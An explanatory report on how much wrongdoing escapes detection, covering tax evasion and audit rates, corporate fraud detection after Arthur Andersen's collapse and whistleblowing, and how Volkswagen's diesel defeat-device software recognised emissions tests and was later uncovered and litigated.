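Buying the structure is never worthwhile for someone hiding $20,000 and always worthwhile for someone hiding $20 million, but for someone hiding $2 million it depends on the audit rate. At a 1% audit rate the structure costs more than it saves, while at 17% it saves nine times its cost. More ordinary audits would therefore push this person to hide the money where those audits cannot detect it. Measured evasion could then fall at higher incomes even while true evasion rose.

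The result depends on rich people still wanting to hide a meaningful share of their income. A high enough penalty for concealment could remove that motive, although the researchers note that harsh penalties such as prison are very rare. The model also allows for hidden evasion by people who are not rich, since some methods, such as taking payment in cash, cost little. The model fits the audit evidence well, but nobody has measured what concealment costs or how much it lowers the chance of detection.

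### The dispute over where the missing income belongs

In 2021 the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticised the first version of the paper. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) point out in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that the critics did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and business evasion. Their main objection concerned the rest of the undetected evasion, which the IRS estimates by comparing examiners (detection controlled estimation). That method gives a national total but does not show whose income went undetected.

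The first version distributed the total by multiplying the amount each examiner found by a fixed number, usually about 3.4. Auten and Splinter replied that an examiner who finds a very large amount has probably been thorough and missed little. In that case, multiplying the amount by 3.4 adds income that doesn't exist and can push the taxpayer into the top 1%. They proposed multipliers that fell from 8 for the smallest findings to 1 for the largest.

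Reck and colleagues answered with an example in which 10% of examiners find all evasion and 90% find a fifth of it. On average they find 28%, so the fixed multiplier is about 3.6. If every evader hides $1 million, those who meet a thorough examiner will appear to have hidden about $3.6 million, and the rest about $0.7 million. The estimated total is right, but one evader in ten ranks too high and the other nine rank too low. These errors could raise or lower the estimate for the top 1%, depending on how evasion is related to income.

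However, when they applied the falling multipliers to the real audit data, estimated evasion in the top 1% went down. They accepted that the fixed multiplier might be too high at the very top, but objected that Auten and Splinter had no empirical basis for their numbers. The 2025 version of the paper no longer uses the fixed multiplier for its main results and gives a range of assumptions instead.

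Auten and Splinter's own estimates of inequality were also disputed. In a statement published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter said that they place 16% of under-reported income in the top 1%, and that their approach fits the audit data. Iselin and Reck observe in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"* (2024) that about two-thirds of estimated under-reporting is not in the audit data, and they argue that Auten and Splinter in effect distribute it in the same way as the part that examiners found. A good fit to the audit data is therefore weak evidence about the income that examiners missed. Guyton and colleagues put the top 1%'s share of under-reported income at 22% to 39%.

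Their range also rests on assumptions. For offshore income, the central estimate of $60 billion assumes that owners hid 95% of the $1,058 billion held in tax havens and earned 6% a year on it. For private businesses, it assumes that 20% of profits went unreported. With these additions and the undetected evasion from the IRS method, people in the top 1% failed to report an estimated 17.1% of their true income. Examiners in the random audits found 2.3%, which implies that they detected about 13% of the unreported dollars. If none of the evasion in dispute belonged to the top 1%, the true figure would be 9.2%, and examiners would still have detected only 25% of the unreported dollars.

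## What share of corporate fraud comes to light, and who finds it?

In the best-known estimate, Dyck and colleagues found that roughly one in three frauds at large US companies came to light in the early 2000s. This is a share of the number of frauds, not of the money involved, and it includes frauds discovered by anyone. In related work, the same researchers found that employees, journalists and industry regulators each exposed more frauds than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

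### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen exposed

Hidden offshore accounts came to light after a crackdown their owners had not expected, and corporate fraud came to light in a similar way. In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies. That autumn an accounting scandal broke at one of them, the energy company Enron, and by the next summer a court had convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. (A higher court later unanimously overturned the conviction.) All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to expose old misstatements before becoming responsible for them. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for similar frauds at other companies.

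Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other firms, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because these frauds began before anyone expected Andersen to fail, the extra scrutiny that followed its failure could expose them but could not have deterred them.

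Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups. Let d be the normal detection rate, and s the share of frauds that came to light under the extra scrutiny. Then:

share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud = prevalence × s

share of other firms with a revealed fraud = prevalence × d

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the unknown prevalence and leaves d / s. If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, s is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate, d.

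For example, suppose each group has 1,000 firms and 100 frauds. If all 100 come to light at the former Andersen clients and 33 at the other firms, the revealed rates are 10% and 3.3%, and the ratio is 0.33. If each group had only 50 frauds, both rates would halve and the ratio would stay the same.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four measures of misconduct. They give the total number of cases for each, and the split between the groups follows from the ratios:

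| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor brought to light | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements of accounts, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud suits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The paper's best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. It pools the top two rows because a new auditor is most likely to catch the violations in them. Pooling all four rows gives 0.38, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.49.

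### From one in three to one firm in ten

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large firms were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, suggests that 10% of large firms were committing fraud, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This percentage moved with the economy, falling from nearly 15% in 2000–2001 to 7% in 2004–2005.

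The 10% depends on which ratio is used, though. The 3.4% comes from securities fraud suits, and the ratio for those suits is 0.47, which would give a prevalence of 7%. Dyck and colleagues used 0.33 because many of these suits do not involve false accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenue depended on a price-fixing deal with Christie's. A new auditor would have been unlikely to notice that, so the scrutiny probably missed more of these frauds, which would make 0.47 too high. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the detection rate behind the 10% comes mostly from restatements, which Dyck and colleagues do not count as fraud.

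The periods do not quite match either. The 3.4% includes frauds that came to light at any time, whereas the ratio covers only 25 months. If the scrutiny had only led to earlier discovery, more fraud should have come to light at the other firms later. Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three measures they could use. This is some evidence that most frauds missed by 2003 stayed hidden.

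Among 7,553 smaller firms, the ratio for restatements was 0.42, close to the figure for large firms, but the ratio for securities fraud suits was only 0.29. Lawyers have less reason to sue a company that cannot pay much, so more of this fraud probably goes unnoticed at small firms.

### Were Andersen's clients more fraudulent than others?

If Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than other companies, more fraud would have come to light among them even with equal scrutiny, and the ratio would be too low. Dyck and colleagues checked this with data from 1998 to 2000, before Andersen collapsed. They used four measures of caught misconduct and two scores that estimate the likelihood of manipulation from a company's accounts. Andersen's clients did not do significantly worse on any of them.

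The scores are the more convincing part of this test because they do not depend on anyone catching the fraud, although they indicate fraud only roughly. If Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients could have committed more fraud than other firms without getting caught more often, and a comparison of caught cases would not show the difference.

Andersen's clients carried more debt than the other firms, and one in five was a utility, compared with one in ten of the others. Before adjustment for such differences, 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of the others had a restatement in those three years. That gap could easily be due to chance, but if it reflected a real difference in prevalence, the normal detection rate for restatements would be 0.40 instead of 0.34.

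The small number of cases is a bigger problem. The estimate of 0.29 for fraud found by auditors depends on seven cases at former Andersen clients. Leaving out the communications and transport industry doubles the ratio to 0.59, which implies that four of the seven cases were in that industry. The ratio for restatements varies much less, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region Dyck and colleagues left out. Those regions included Enron's home state of Texas, where other researchers had found that clients of Andersen's Houston office manipulated their earnings more than its competitors' clients did.

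### Did the scrutiny expose every fraud?

Changing audit firms almost certainly did not expose every fraud, because even a new auditor can miss a well-hidden one. About a quarter of the clients that changed firms also kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm. Dyck and colleagues argue that the new firm would still have reviewed the accounts, and they quote supporting testimony from the head of one such firm, Grant Thornton.

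The ratio is d / s, so if s is below 1, the true detection rate is below the ratio. This is what a ratio of 0.33 would mean for different values of s:

| Share of frauds exposed at former Andersen clients | Normal detection rate | Prevalence of securities fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 27% | 13% |
| 50% | 17% | 20% |

Scrutiny of other companies also rose after Enron, so their detection rate in 2002 and 2003 was probably higher than in ordinary years. This is another reason to treat 0.33 as an upper bound.

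The argument for an upper bound assumes that every revealed case was a real violation. All the securities cases are allegations that companies settled out of court. For the auditor measure, Dyck and colleagues excluded suits that a judge dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, but a company may pay more than that to end bad publicity. If nervous auditors and eager lawyers raised more weak allegations against former Andersen clients than against other companies, the ratio would be too low. For example, if 10 of the 51 restatements at former Andersen clients corrected accounting that another auditor would have accepted, the ratio would be 0.42 instead of 0.34.

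This is a serious possibility, because Dyck and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft of the paper that the new auditors were dealing with everything from gross errors to overly aggressive reporting, and that their conservative bias was well documented. Incomplete scrutiny seems likely to be the larger of the two errors, since 0.33 is correct only if no fraud escaped scrutiny, but nobody has measured either.

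The 2014 draft estimated a detection rate of 0.27 and a prevalence of one firm in seven. It counted frauds that auditors revealed between 2002 and 2006, which affected 2.17% of former Andersen clients and 0.57% of other firms. The estimated prevalence later fell from 15% to 10%. A little over half of that drop came from a higher estimated detection rate, and the rest from a lower count of caught frauds.

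The draft also used a method that did not involve Andersen. It identified six conditions that make discovery more likely, such as many analysts following the company or rewards for whistleblowers. The model predicted that 8.4% of firms would get caught if all six conditions held and 1.8% otherwise, a ratio of 0.22. Managers who expect close attention presumably commit less fraud, so this ratio too probably exceeds the true detection rate.

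### Models that estimate fraud and detection together

Other researchers have used statistical models instead of relying on a sudden event. Like Feinstein's model of tax audits, Wang's 2013 model has one equation for whether a firm commits fraud and another for whether a fraud is detected.

Separating the two requires a variable that affects detection but could not have affected the decision to cheat. An unexpected fall in the share price is a good candidate. It prompts lawyers to look for a reason to sue, but a manager who began cheating two years earlier could not have foreseen it. Suppose two groups of firms looked alike when their managers decided whether to cheat, and then one group's shares collapsed. If 6% of that group get caught and only 2% of the other, the collapse tripled the detection rate. As with Feinstein's tax examiners, however, only the model's assumptions determine whether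 the rate rose from 10% to 30% or from 30% to 90%.

Dyck and colleagues report that models of this kind have produced prevalence estimates of 10% to 15%. They also cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs, which put the share of firms misrepresenting their performance at 18%. These figures are similar but rest on different definitions, so they only weakly support each other.

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, reached a much lower detection rate by modelling the choices of chief executives. (GAAP is the US set of accounting rules.) In her model, a chief executive gains from a high share price, decides each year how far to misstate earnings, and faces a penalty only if the misstatement is detected. She then estimated the chance of detection and the penalty that would lead self-interested executives to produce the restatements and share prices seen between 2003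 and 2010.

The estimated chance of detecting misstated revenue was 2.95% a year, or 13.9% over five years (1 − 0.9705⁵). An executive whose misstatement was detected had a 15% chance of losing the job. Because these risks are so low, 60% of chief executives in the model misstate earnings at least once.

Over two years, her rate is about 6%, while the Andersen comparison gives 33%. Part of the gap may be real, because her figure covers misstatements of any size, and small ones are presumably easier to miss. But part of it may come from her model, which leaves out executives who would refuse to lie even if nobody could find out. If there are many such executives, fewer misstate earnings than the model implies, and the restatements are a larger share of all misstatements.

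*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2020, revised 2023) appears to provide the newest estimate. Using a statistical model trained on SEC and other enforcement cases, it estimates that 22.3% of listed firms misrepresent their finances in ways that regulators could punish in an average year. A violation lasts 3.1 years on average, so about 7.2% of firms start one each year, and regulators eventually sanction 3.5% of those. If the model misclassifies some honest firms as violators, 22.3% is too high and 3.5% is too low.

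These rates are so far apart largely because they are shares of different things:

| Estimate | Violation | What counts as detection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Accounting fraud and restatements at large firms | Anyone reveals it within about two years | 33% at most |
| Zakolyukina | A chief executive misstates revenue | The firm restates its accounts within five years | 14% |
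| Alawadhi and colleagues | A firm starts misreporting that regulators could punish | A regulator eventually sanctions it | 3.5% |

Corporate fraud is much more likely to come to light than to be punished by a regulator. From 2001 to 2014, the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors filed about 220 securities class actions a year. *The road not taken*, a study of misreporting that the SEC did not punish, cites evidence of geographic and political biases in the SEC's choice of cases.

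### Who finds corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined who set off the discovery of 216 alleged frauds. They started with 2,171 securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. They narrowed these to 501 by keeping only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then to 216 by removing dismissed suits, small settlements and other doubtful cases. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news items. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off the discovery at Enron, although the press usually calls an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower.

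| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and agencies other than the SEC | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Most of the remaining cases involved short sellers, who rarely reveal themselves. The researchers inferred their role from an unusual rise in bets against the company's shares in the months before the news broke. The researchers may have undercounted employees, since an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst.

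Easy access to information seems to explain much of this pattern. An employee or an industry regulator may come across a fraud during normal work, while the SEC has to look for it among thousands of companies. Journalists' share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements, perhaps because exposing a giant fraud can make a reporter's career.

After Enron, auditors' share of cases also rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's rose from 5% to 10%. By then, a new standard had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The extra attention of those years may explain some of the increase. Either way, auditors seem to have been able to find more fraud than they did before the scandals.

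Insiders play an even greater role in exposing frauds against an employer. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report on such cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Internal audit found 15% of the frauds, management review 13%, and external auditors only 2%. Just 11% of the perpetrators took no steps to hide what they did, and forged paper documents were the most common method of concealment.

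ACFE asked its members to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402. Each investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The second requirement may over-represent frauds found through tips, because an informant often names the culprit. Most of the cases involved employees or managers stealing from their organisation or taking bribes, and only 6% involved false financial statements, so the results provide little evidence about companies that deceive outsiders.

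Both samples contain only detected frauds, so the 43% is the share of detected frauds that tips exposed, not the share of all frauds. If one fraud in three comes to light and tips expose 43% of those, tips expose about one fraud in seven.

### Does paying whistleblowers help?

The best evidence on whether rewards lead employees to expose fraud comes from a US law, the False Claims Act, which gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry have a better chance of a reward than most. Dyck and colleagues found that employees had exposed 41% of the health care frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when they controlled for other industry characteristics. Successful whistleblowers in the sample collected an average of $46.7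 million under the law.

When employees expose a larger share of the frauds that come to light, the total number exposed may or may not rise. Suppose people other than employees expose 30 of every 100 frauds in any industry. Employees would have to expose about 5 more to account for 14% of discoveries, and about 21 more to account for 41%, so the total detection rate would be 35% in the first case and 51% in the second. But if the reward only encourages employees to report frauds that a journalist or regulator would have exposed later, the total might barely change. The 2014 draft found that significantly more frauds came to light in industries where such rewards were common, after controlling for company size and performance. This gives some support to the idea that rewards increase detection, but fraud could also be more common in those industries, so the effect remains uncertain.

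An employee who reports fraud without a reward has little to gain and a lot to lose. In 82% of the cases where the whistleblower's name was public, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. In 45% of cases the employee stayed anonymous. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers at listed companies legal protection, but Dyck and colleagues, whose data covered about two years after the law passed, found no evidence that it had any effect in that time.

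Companies can also make fraud easier to report. In the ACFE survey, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline, and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines tend to have other controls as well, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. Someone also has to act on the reports. The SEC received six substantive complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff and failed to stop his fraud.

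## How did diesel cars pass emissions tests while breaking the limits on the road?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because software in the engine's computer recognised the official laboratory test, ran the emission controls fully during it, and cut them back in ordinary driving. Every model had to pass such a test before going on sale, but the tests almost never caught this violation. In 2015 the company admitted putting the software in 11 million vehicles. It has since paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report.

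Software of this kind is a defeat device. European law defines one as any part of a car's design that senses a variable such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response, making them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. US law is very similar. Both allow exceptions, for example to protect the engine from damage.

### What the official test requires

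In the official test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed prescribed for every second while instruments measure the exhaust. The rules also fix the laboratory's temperature and the car's condition. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study of the software behind the scandal, describes the American city test, which lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 miles an hour. Its European counterpart at the time, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), lasted about 20 minutes.

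Regulators fix and publish the emissions test procedure so that any laboratory can repeat it and get comparable results. But this also lets manufacturers know in advance how their cars will be tested. The car is driven on rollers, where nobody needs to turn the steering wheel, through a set sequence of speeds that hardly any real journey follows. Engineers call tuning a car to the test "cycle beating".

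Cars were passing emissions tests while breaking the limits on the road before Volkswagen's software. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engines from stalling but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The official test took place with the air conditioning off, so it missed the excess. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

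The Cadillac example also shows that a defeat device can work without recognising the test accurately. The car will fail if the software mistakes a test for ordinary driving, but if it mistakes ordinary driving for a test, the car runs clean for a while and the manufacturer loses very little. Volkswagen's software therefore assumed that a test was under way until something ruled it out.

Until 2017, European limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutants at the centre of the scandal, applied only to the laboratory result. Both sides in the English diesel emissions litigation accepted that the cars did not have to meet those limits outside the test, according to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). A European diesel that emitted five times the limit on the road was therefore not in violation for that reason alone, but it was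 if a prohibited defeat device caused the excess.

### How the software told a test from a drive

Contag and colleagues worked out the test-detection logic from the software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, which built the engine computer and wrote its code, called the detection routine the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name with no apparent link to emissions tests. The routine output 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving.

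When the engine started, the software checked the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil, and the air pressure. One version required temperatures between −50°C and 140°C and a pressure of at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical at an altitude of about 2,000 metres. Nearly every car in ordinary use would meet these conditions, so nearly every journey began in test mode.

The software then checked whether to leave that mode. Early versions used simple criteria, such as the number of engine revolutions since the start or the time since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point. From about May 2007, the software also compared the distance travelled with the distance a car would have covered by the same point in an official test.

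Suppose a test covers 6 km in its first ten minutes, and the software accepts distances between 5.5 and 6.5 km. If a driver in heavy traffic has covered only 4 km by then, the car is outside this band, so the software rules out that test. The software stored a band for each of several tests, at first five, later seven and eventually ten. Once the car had been outside each band at least once, the software switched to its normal driving mode and stayed there.

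Some bands matched a single test closely, while others were wide enough to fit many, including one that fitted ten test cycles. An ordinary journey is more likely to be mistaken for a test when the band is wide, and by December 2014 some software for the Passat had an extra check to prevent this. If the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software ruled out the tests with wide bands. Contag and colleagues point out that California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

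### What changed in the engine

The value from the acoustic condition selected between two sets of engine settings and could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated. Recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers the oxygen level and combustion temperature, so less NOx forms. In documents from 2005, the value affected little beyond fuel injection. By 2009, it affected as many as ten subsystems, including the particulate filter.

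Cleaner settings had drawbacks that a buyer would notice. Recirculating exhaust produces more soot, which fills the particulate filter faster. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, against a required 120,000. Other cars stored NOx in a trap, and the engine had to burn extra fuel every few minutes to empty it. A third method injects a urea solution into the exhaust, and drivers have to refill the urea tank if it runs out between services.

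Fiat's 500X used a simpler method. Its software had separate rules for emptying the NOx trap, which Bosch's documents labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules stopped applying 1,600 seconds after the engine started, or once it had burned 1.3 litres of fuel, and the software then emptied the trap less often. The whole European test takes less than 1,600 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. This may have been literally true, because a timer does not detect a test.

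### How the excess came to light

Measurements had shown for years that European diesels emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to know whether the same manufacturers' American models did better. The US limit was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 grams per kilometre), less than a quarter of the Euro 5 limit of 0.18 grams per kilometre. If diesels met the American limit on the road, European regulators could demand cleaner cars too. The ICCT expected good results and was not looking for fraud.

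The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned engineers at West Virginia University who had measured truck exhaust with portable equipment. In 2013 they fitted this equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle.

| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit |
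|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them in a laboratory. The BMW's results were strong evidence that a diesel could stay within the limit on American roads. But in the university's May 2014 report, the engineers could not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions and did not accuse anyone. A faulty part or an unsuitable setting, rather than cheating, could have caused them.

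The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars in the US to install new software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and admitted that employees had misled regulators about a software update in 2014. The employees had presented the update as an improvement, but knew it would turn off the emission controls more quickly outside a test.

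CARB began testing the updated cars in May 2015 and found that their NOx was still too high on the road. It then designed its own laboratory test, which repeated one part of the official cycle several times. This sequence did not match a known test, and NOx rose as the test went on. CARB and the EPA told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that its cars had a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA announced the violation. The cars' NOx emissions had reached up to 40 times the US limit.

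Employees had known about the software since around 2006, according to the guilty plea, but the first public evidence came from outsiders who had no access to the company's records and simply measured the exhaust in a different way. The threat to withhold approval mattered at least as much as the measurements, because until then Volkswagen could keep offering technical explanations. The admission came 16 months after the university's report.

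### Why routine checks missed it

Manufacturers ran most of the official tests themselves. The US government's fuel economy website says the EPA confirms about 15% to 20% of the results in its own laboratory. Manufacturers also had to test some cars that customers had been driving for years, but those tests took place in a laboratory too.

Repeating all of the tests instead of 15% of them would not have helped the EPA, because Volkswagen's software would have recognised the agency's test as easily as the company's own. This is a nearly pure case of the blind spot described earlier.

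The EPA had good reason to know about the blind spot. Besides the Cadillac case, it had settled in 1998 with seven makers of truck engines whose software reduced NOx control during steady motorway driving. Afterwards it used portable equipment mainly to test trucks, where it had already found cheating. A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2017 that national authorities had not looked for defeat devices in cars before September 2015, although specialists generally knew that emissions were high on the road.

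Regulators also cannot learn anything about a car's software by measuring its exhaust. Contag and colleagues argue that they therefore had to rely on heavy fines to discourage cheating. The €32 billion Volkswagen paid was about €2,900 per car for 11 million cars. By the rule that a fine must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, a penalty of that size would deter a company with a 10% chance of being caught only if cheating gained it less than €290 per car. Most of the money went to the United States, where Volkswagen had sold only a small share of the cars, so the average penalty per car elsewhere was far lower.

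### Reading the software instead

Contag and colleagues also tried to find defeat devices without driving any cars. They wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches a copy of an engine computer's software (a firmware image) for the kind of check that Volkswagen used. It works in four steps:

1. It finds a standard function that reads a value from a stored curve, such as the greatest distance that a car could have covered after a given time.
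2. It looks for pairs of calls to this function that use the same time but different curves, since a band needs an upper and a lower edge.
3. It checks whether the software uses both results to test if a third number, the distance travelled, lies between them.
4. It extracts the two curves and compares them with published test cycles.

The comparison excludes the final 10% of each cycle because some of Volkswagen's bands ended slightly before the test did. The program usually took less than two minutes per image, at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test.

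The researchers ran their analysis tool on 963 firmware images from the Volkswagen group, dated 2009 to 2016, and it could analyse 924 of them. It found a potential defeat device in 406 (44% of those analysed). In 333 (36%), at least one of the bands used to recognise a test drive was active. The other 73 contained the code, but the manufacturer had set the bands so that no journey could fit them.

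These are shares of software versions, and some car models may have had more versions than others. The images came from car tuners and from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, so they are not a random sample even of Volkswagens. The word "potential" matters because the program showed that the software checked for a test, but not always that the check changed anything. For exhaust recirculation, it confirmed an effect on the settings in 247 of the 406 images. Some of the images that contain the check are from 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, and the company may have left the code in place while cancelling its effect.

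The program could not recognise Fiat's timer because it involves no curves. It would also have missed devices that rely on engine speed, air temperature or pressure, and physical tricks such as over-inflating the tyres for the test. The researchers found the Fiat timer by reading the documents and software themselves, after a German environmental group reported high emissions from the car.

A road test can reveal excess emissions from any kind of device, known or unknown, but does not show whether a defeat device, a fault or a permitted adjustment caused them. Software analysis can show the mechanism and may provide evidence of intent, but an automated search such as CurveDiff finds only the kinds of device its designers already know about. In the Volkswagen case, the road tests had to come first because nobody could have written CurveDiff without a known defeat device to work from.

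### How many other cars had a defeat device?

The broadest estimate comes from the ICCT, which in 2023 reassessed emissions data on diesel cars from across Europe. It found "suspicious" emissions, high enough to suggest a defeat device that European law prohibits, in 85% of official laboratory tests of Euro 5 cars and 77% of those of Euro 6 cars approved before road testing began. It also estimated that about 13 million diesels with even higher emissions, which it called "extreme", were still on the roads of the EU and the UK.

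The 85% and 77% are shares of tests, and authorities may have chosen models that they already suspected. A high reading also does not show what caused it. Volkswagen still seems unlikely to have been an isolated case, because the results cover many manufacturers and the shares are so large. But whether the other cars broke the law depends on the definition of a defeat device, which two rounds of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made much wider than most regulators had assumed.

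In December 2020 the court ruled that software is a defeat device if it improves emission control during approval tests, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. It also held that manufacturers could justify such a device only by the need to protect the engine from sudden and exceptional damage, not from ageing or clogging up.

The rulings of July 2022 concerned cars that Volkswagen had already repaired. *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors*, an English judgment from 2020, records that Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, sent Volkswagen three letters in late 2015 requiring it to fix the cars. The new software no longer checked whether the car was being tested, but it recirculated exhaust gas at the full rate only below 1,000 metres of altitude and between 15°C and 33°C. Engineers call such a temperature range a thermal window. The laboratory test took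 place at 20°C to 30°C, within that window.

The court held that this temperature window was also a defeat device, because temperatures below 15°C are normal in much of Europe. A manufacturer could justify it only if it prevented an immediate risk of damage serious enough to endanger people in a moving car. Even then, it was not allowed if it would reduce emissions controls for most of the year.

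The KBA had approved the repair. Legally, the court's rulings clarify what the regulation had always meant, so a car with such a window may have been in violation from the day it was sold. But the inspectors knew about the window, or at least about windows like it, and considered them lawful. Counting all these cars as undetected violations would make the detection rate before 2015 look extremely low, partly because of a disagreement about the law rather than concealment.

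### The English cases

The largest court case on these questions so far is in London, where about 1.6 million owners are suing a wide range of manufacturers. On 10 July 2026 the High Court ruled on 20 sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Cockerill (2026), the judgment in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, covered about 40 alleged devices. The owners claimed that around seven of the devices recognised the test and that the rest made the emissions controls work better in the test than outside it. Nobody alleged that any of these cars had the same device as Volkswagen's.

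The manufacturers denied that their cars had any prohibited devices. According to Crown Office Chambers (2026), whose barristers represented Renault, they argued that the disputed functions were appropriate technical responses to the difficulties of combustion in varied driving conditions. Recirculated exhaust leaves soot and sticky deposits, which can jam a valve and cause the engine to stall. Too much urea can send toxic ammonia out of the tailpipe. Some manufacturers also argued that it made no sense to cut NOx if doing so increased carbon dioxide emissions. The judge accepted that the risks from recirculation were real and well known, though the two sides disagreed about how serious they were.

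She thought that both sides' arguments led to extreme results. On the owners' reading, practically every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel would have contained a prohibited device. Some manufacturers' arguments came close to allowing them to do anything as long as the car passed the test.

The judge defined a defeat device narrowly, as one that senses some feature of the test and is meant to make the emissions controls work better during it. She declined to follow one of the EU court's 2022 rulings, which is not binding in England because it came after Brexit. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that she found the ruling was based on a factual error and had serious flaws in its reasoning.

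Leigh Day (2026), a firm representing the owners, confirmed that three of the 20 cars had a prohibited device under this definition. In a later ruling in the same case, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, Constable (2026) described how the devices worked. In one Mercedes, a function that controlled the engine's coolant temperature ran on a timer. When the engine started at a temperature the test allowed, the timer ran slightly longer than the test. Mercedes removed this function in a software update in December 2015, three months after Volkswagen's admission. In two Peugeot-Citroën cars, the engine could split each main injection of fuel in two. The conditions for this coincided with the motorway section of the official test, but in a road test the engine did it for only one second.

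The judge also considered how she would have ruled under a wider definition of a prohibited device, which did not require the device to recognise the test. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 cars would then have had one. The EU court's approach might find more, because the judge limited normal driving to temperatures between 3°C and 30°C and altitudes up to about 600 metres.

| Evidence | Share | What it is a share of |
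|---|---|---|
| ICCT, Euro 5 | 85% | Official laboratory tests with suspicious emissions |
| ICCT, Euro 6 before road testing | 77% | Official laboratory tests with suspicious emissions |
| Contag and colleagues | 44% | Volkswagen group software images with a potential device |
| Cockerill, narrow definition | 15% | Sample cars with a prohibited device |
| Cockerill, wider definition | 60% | Sample cars with a prohibited device, by the owners' count |

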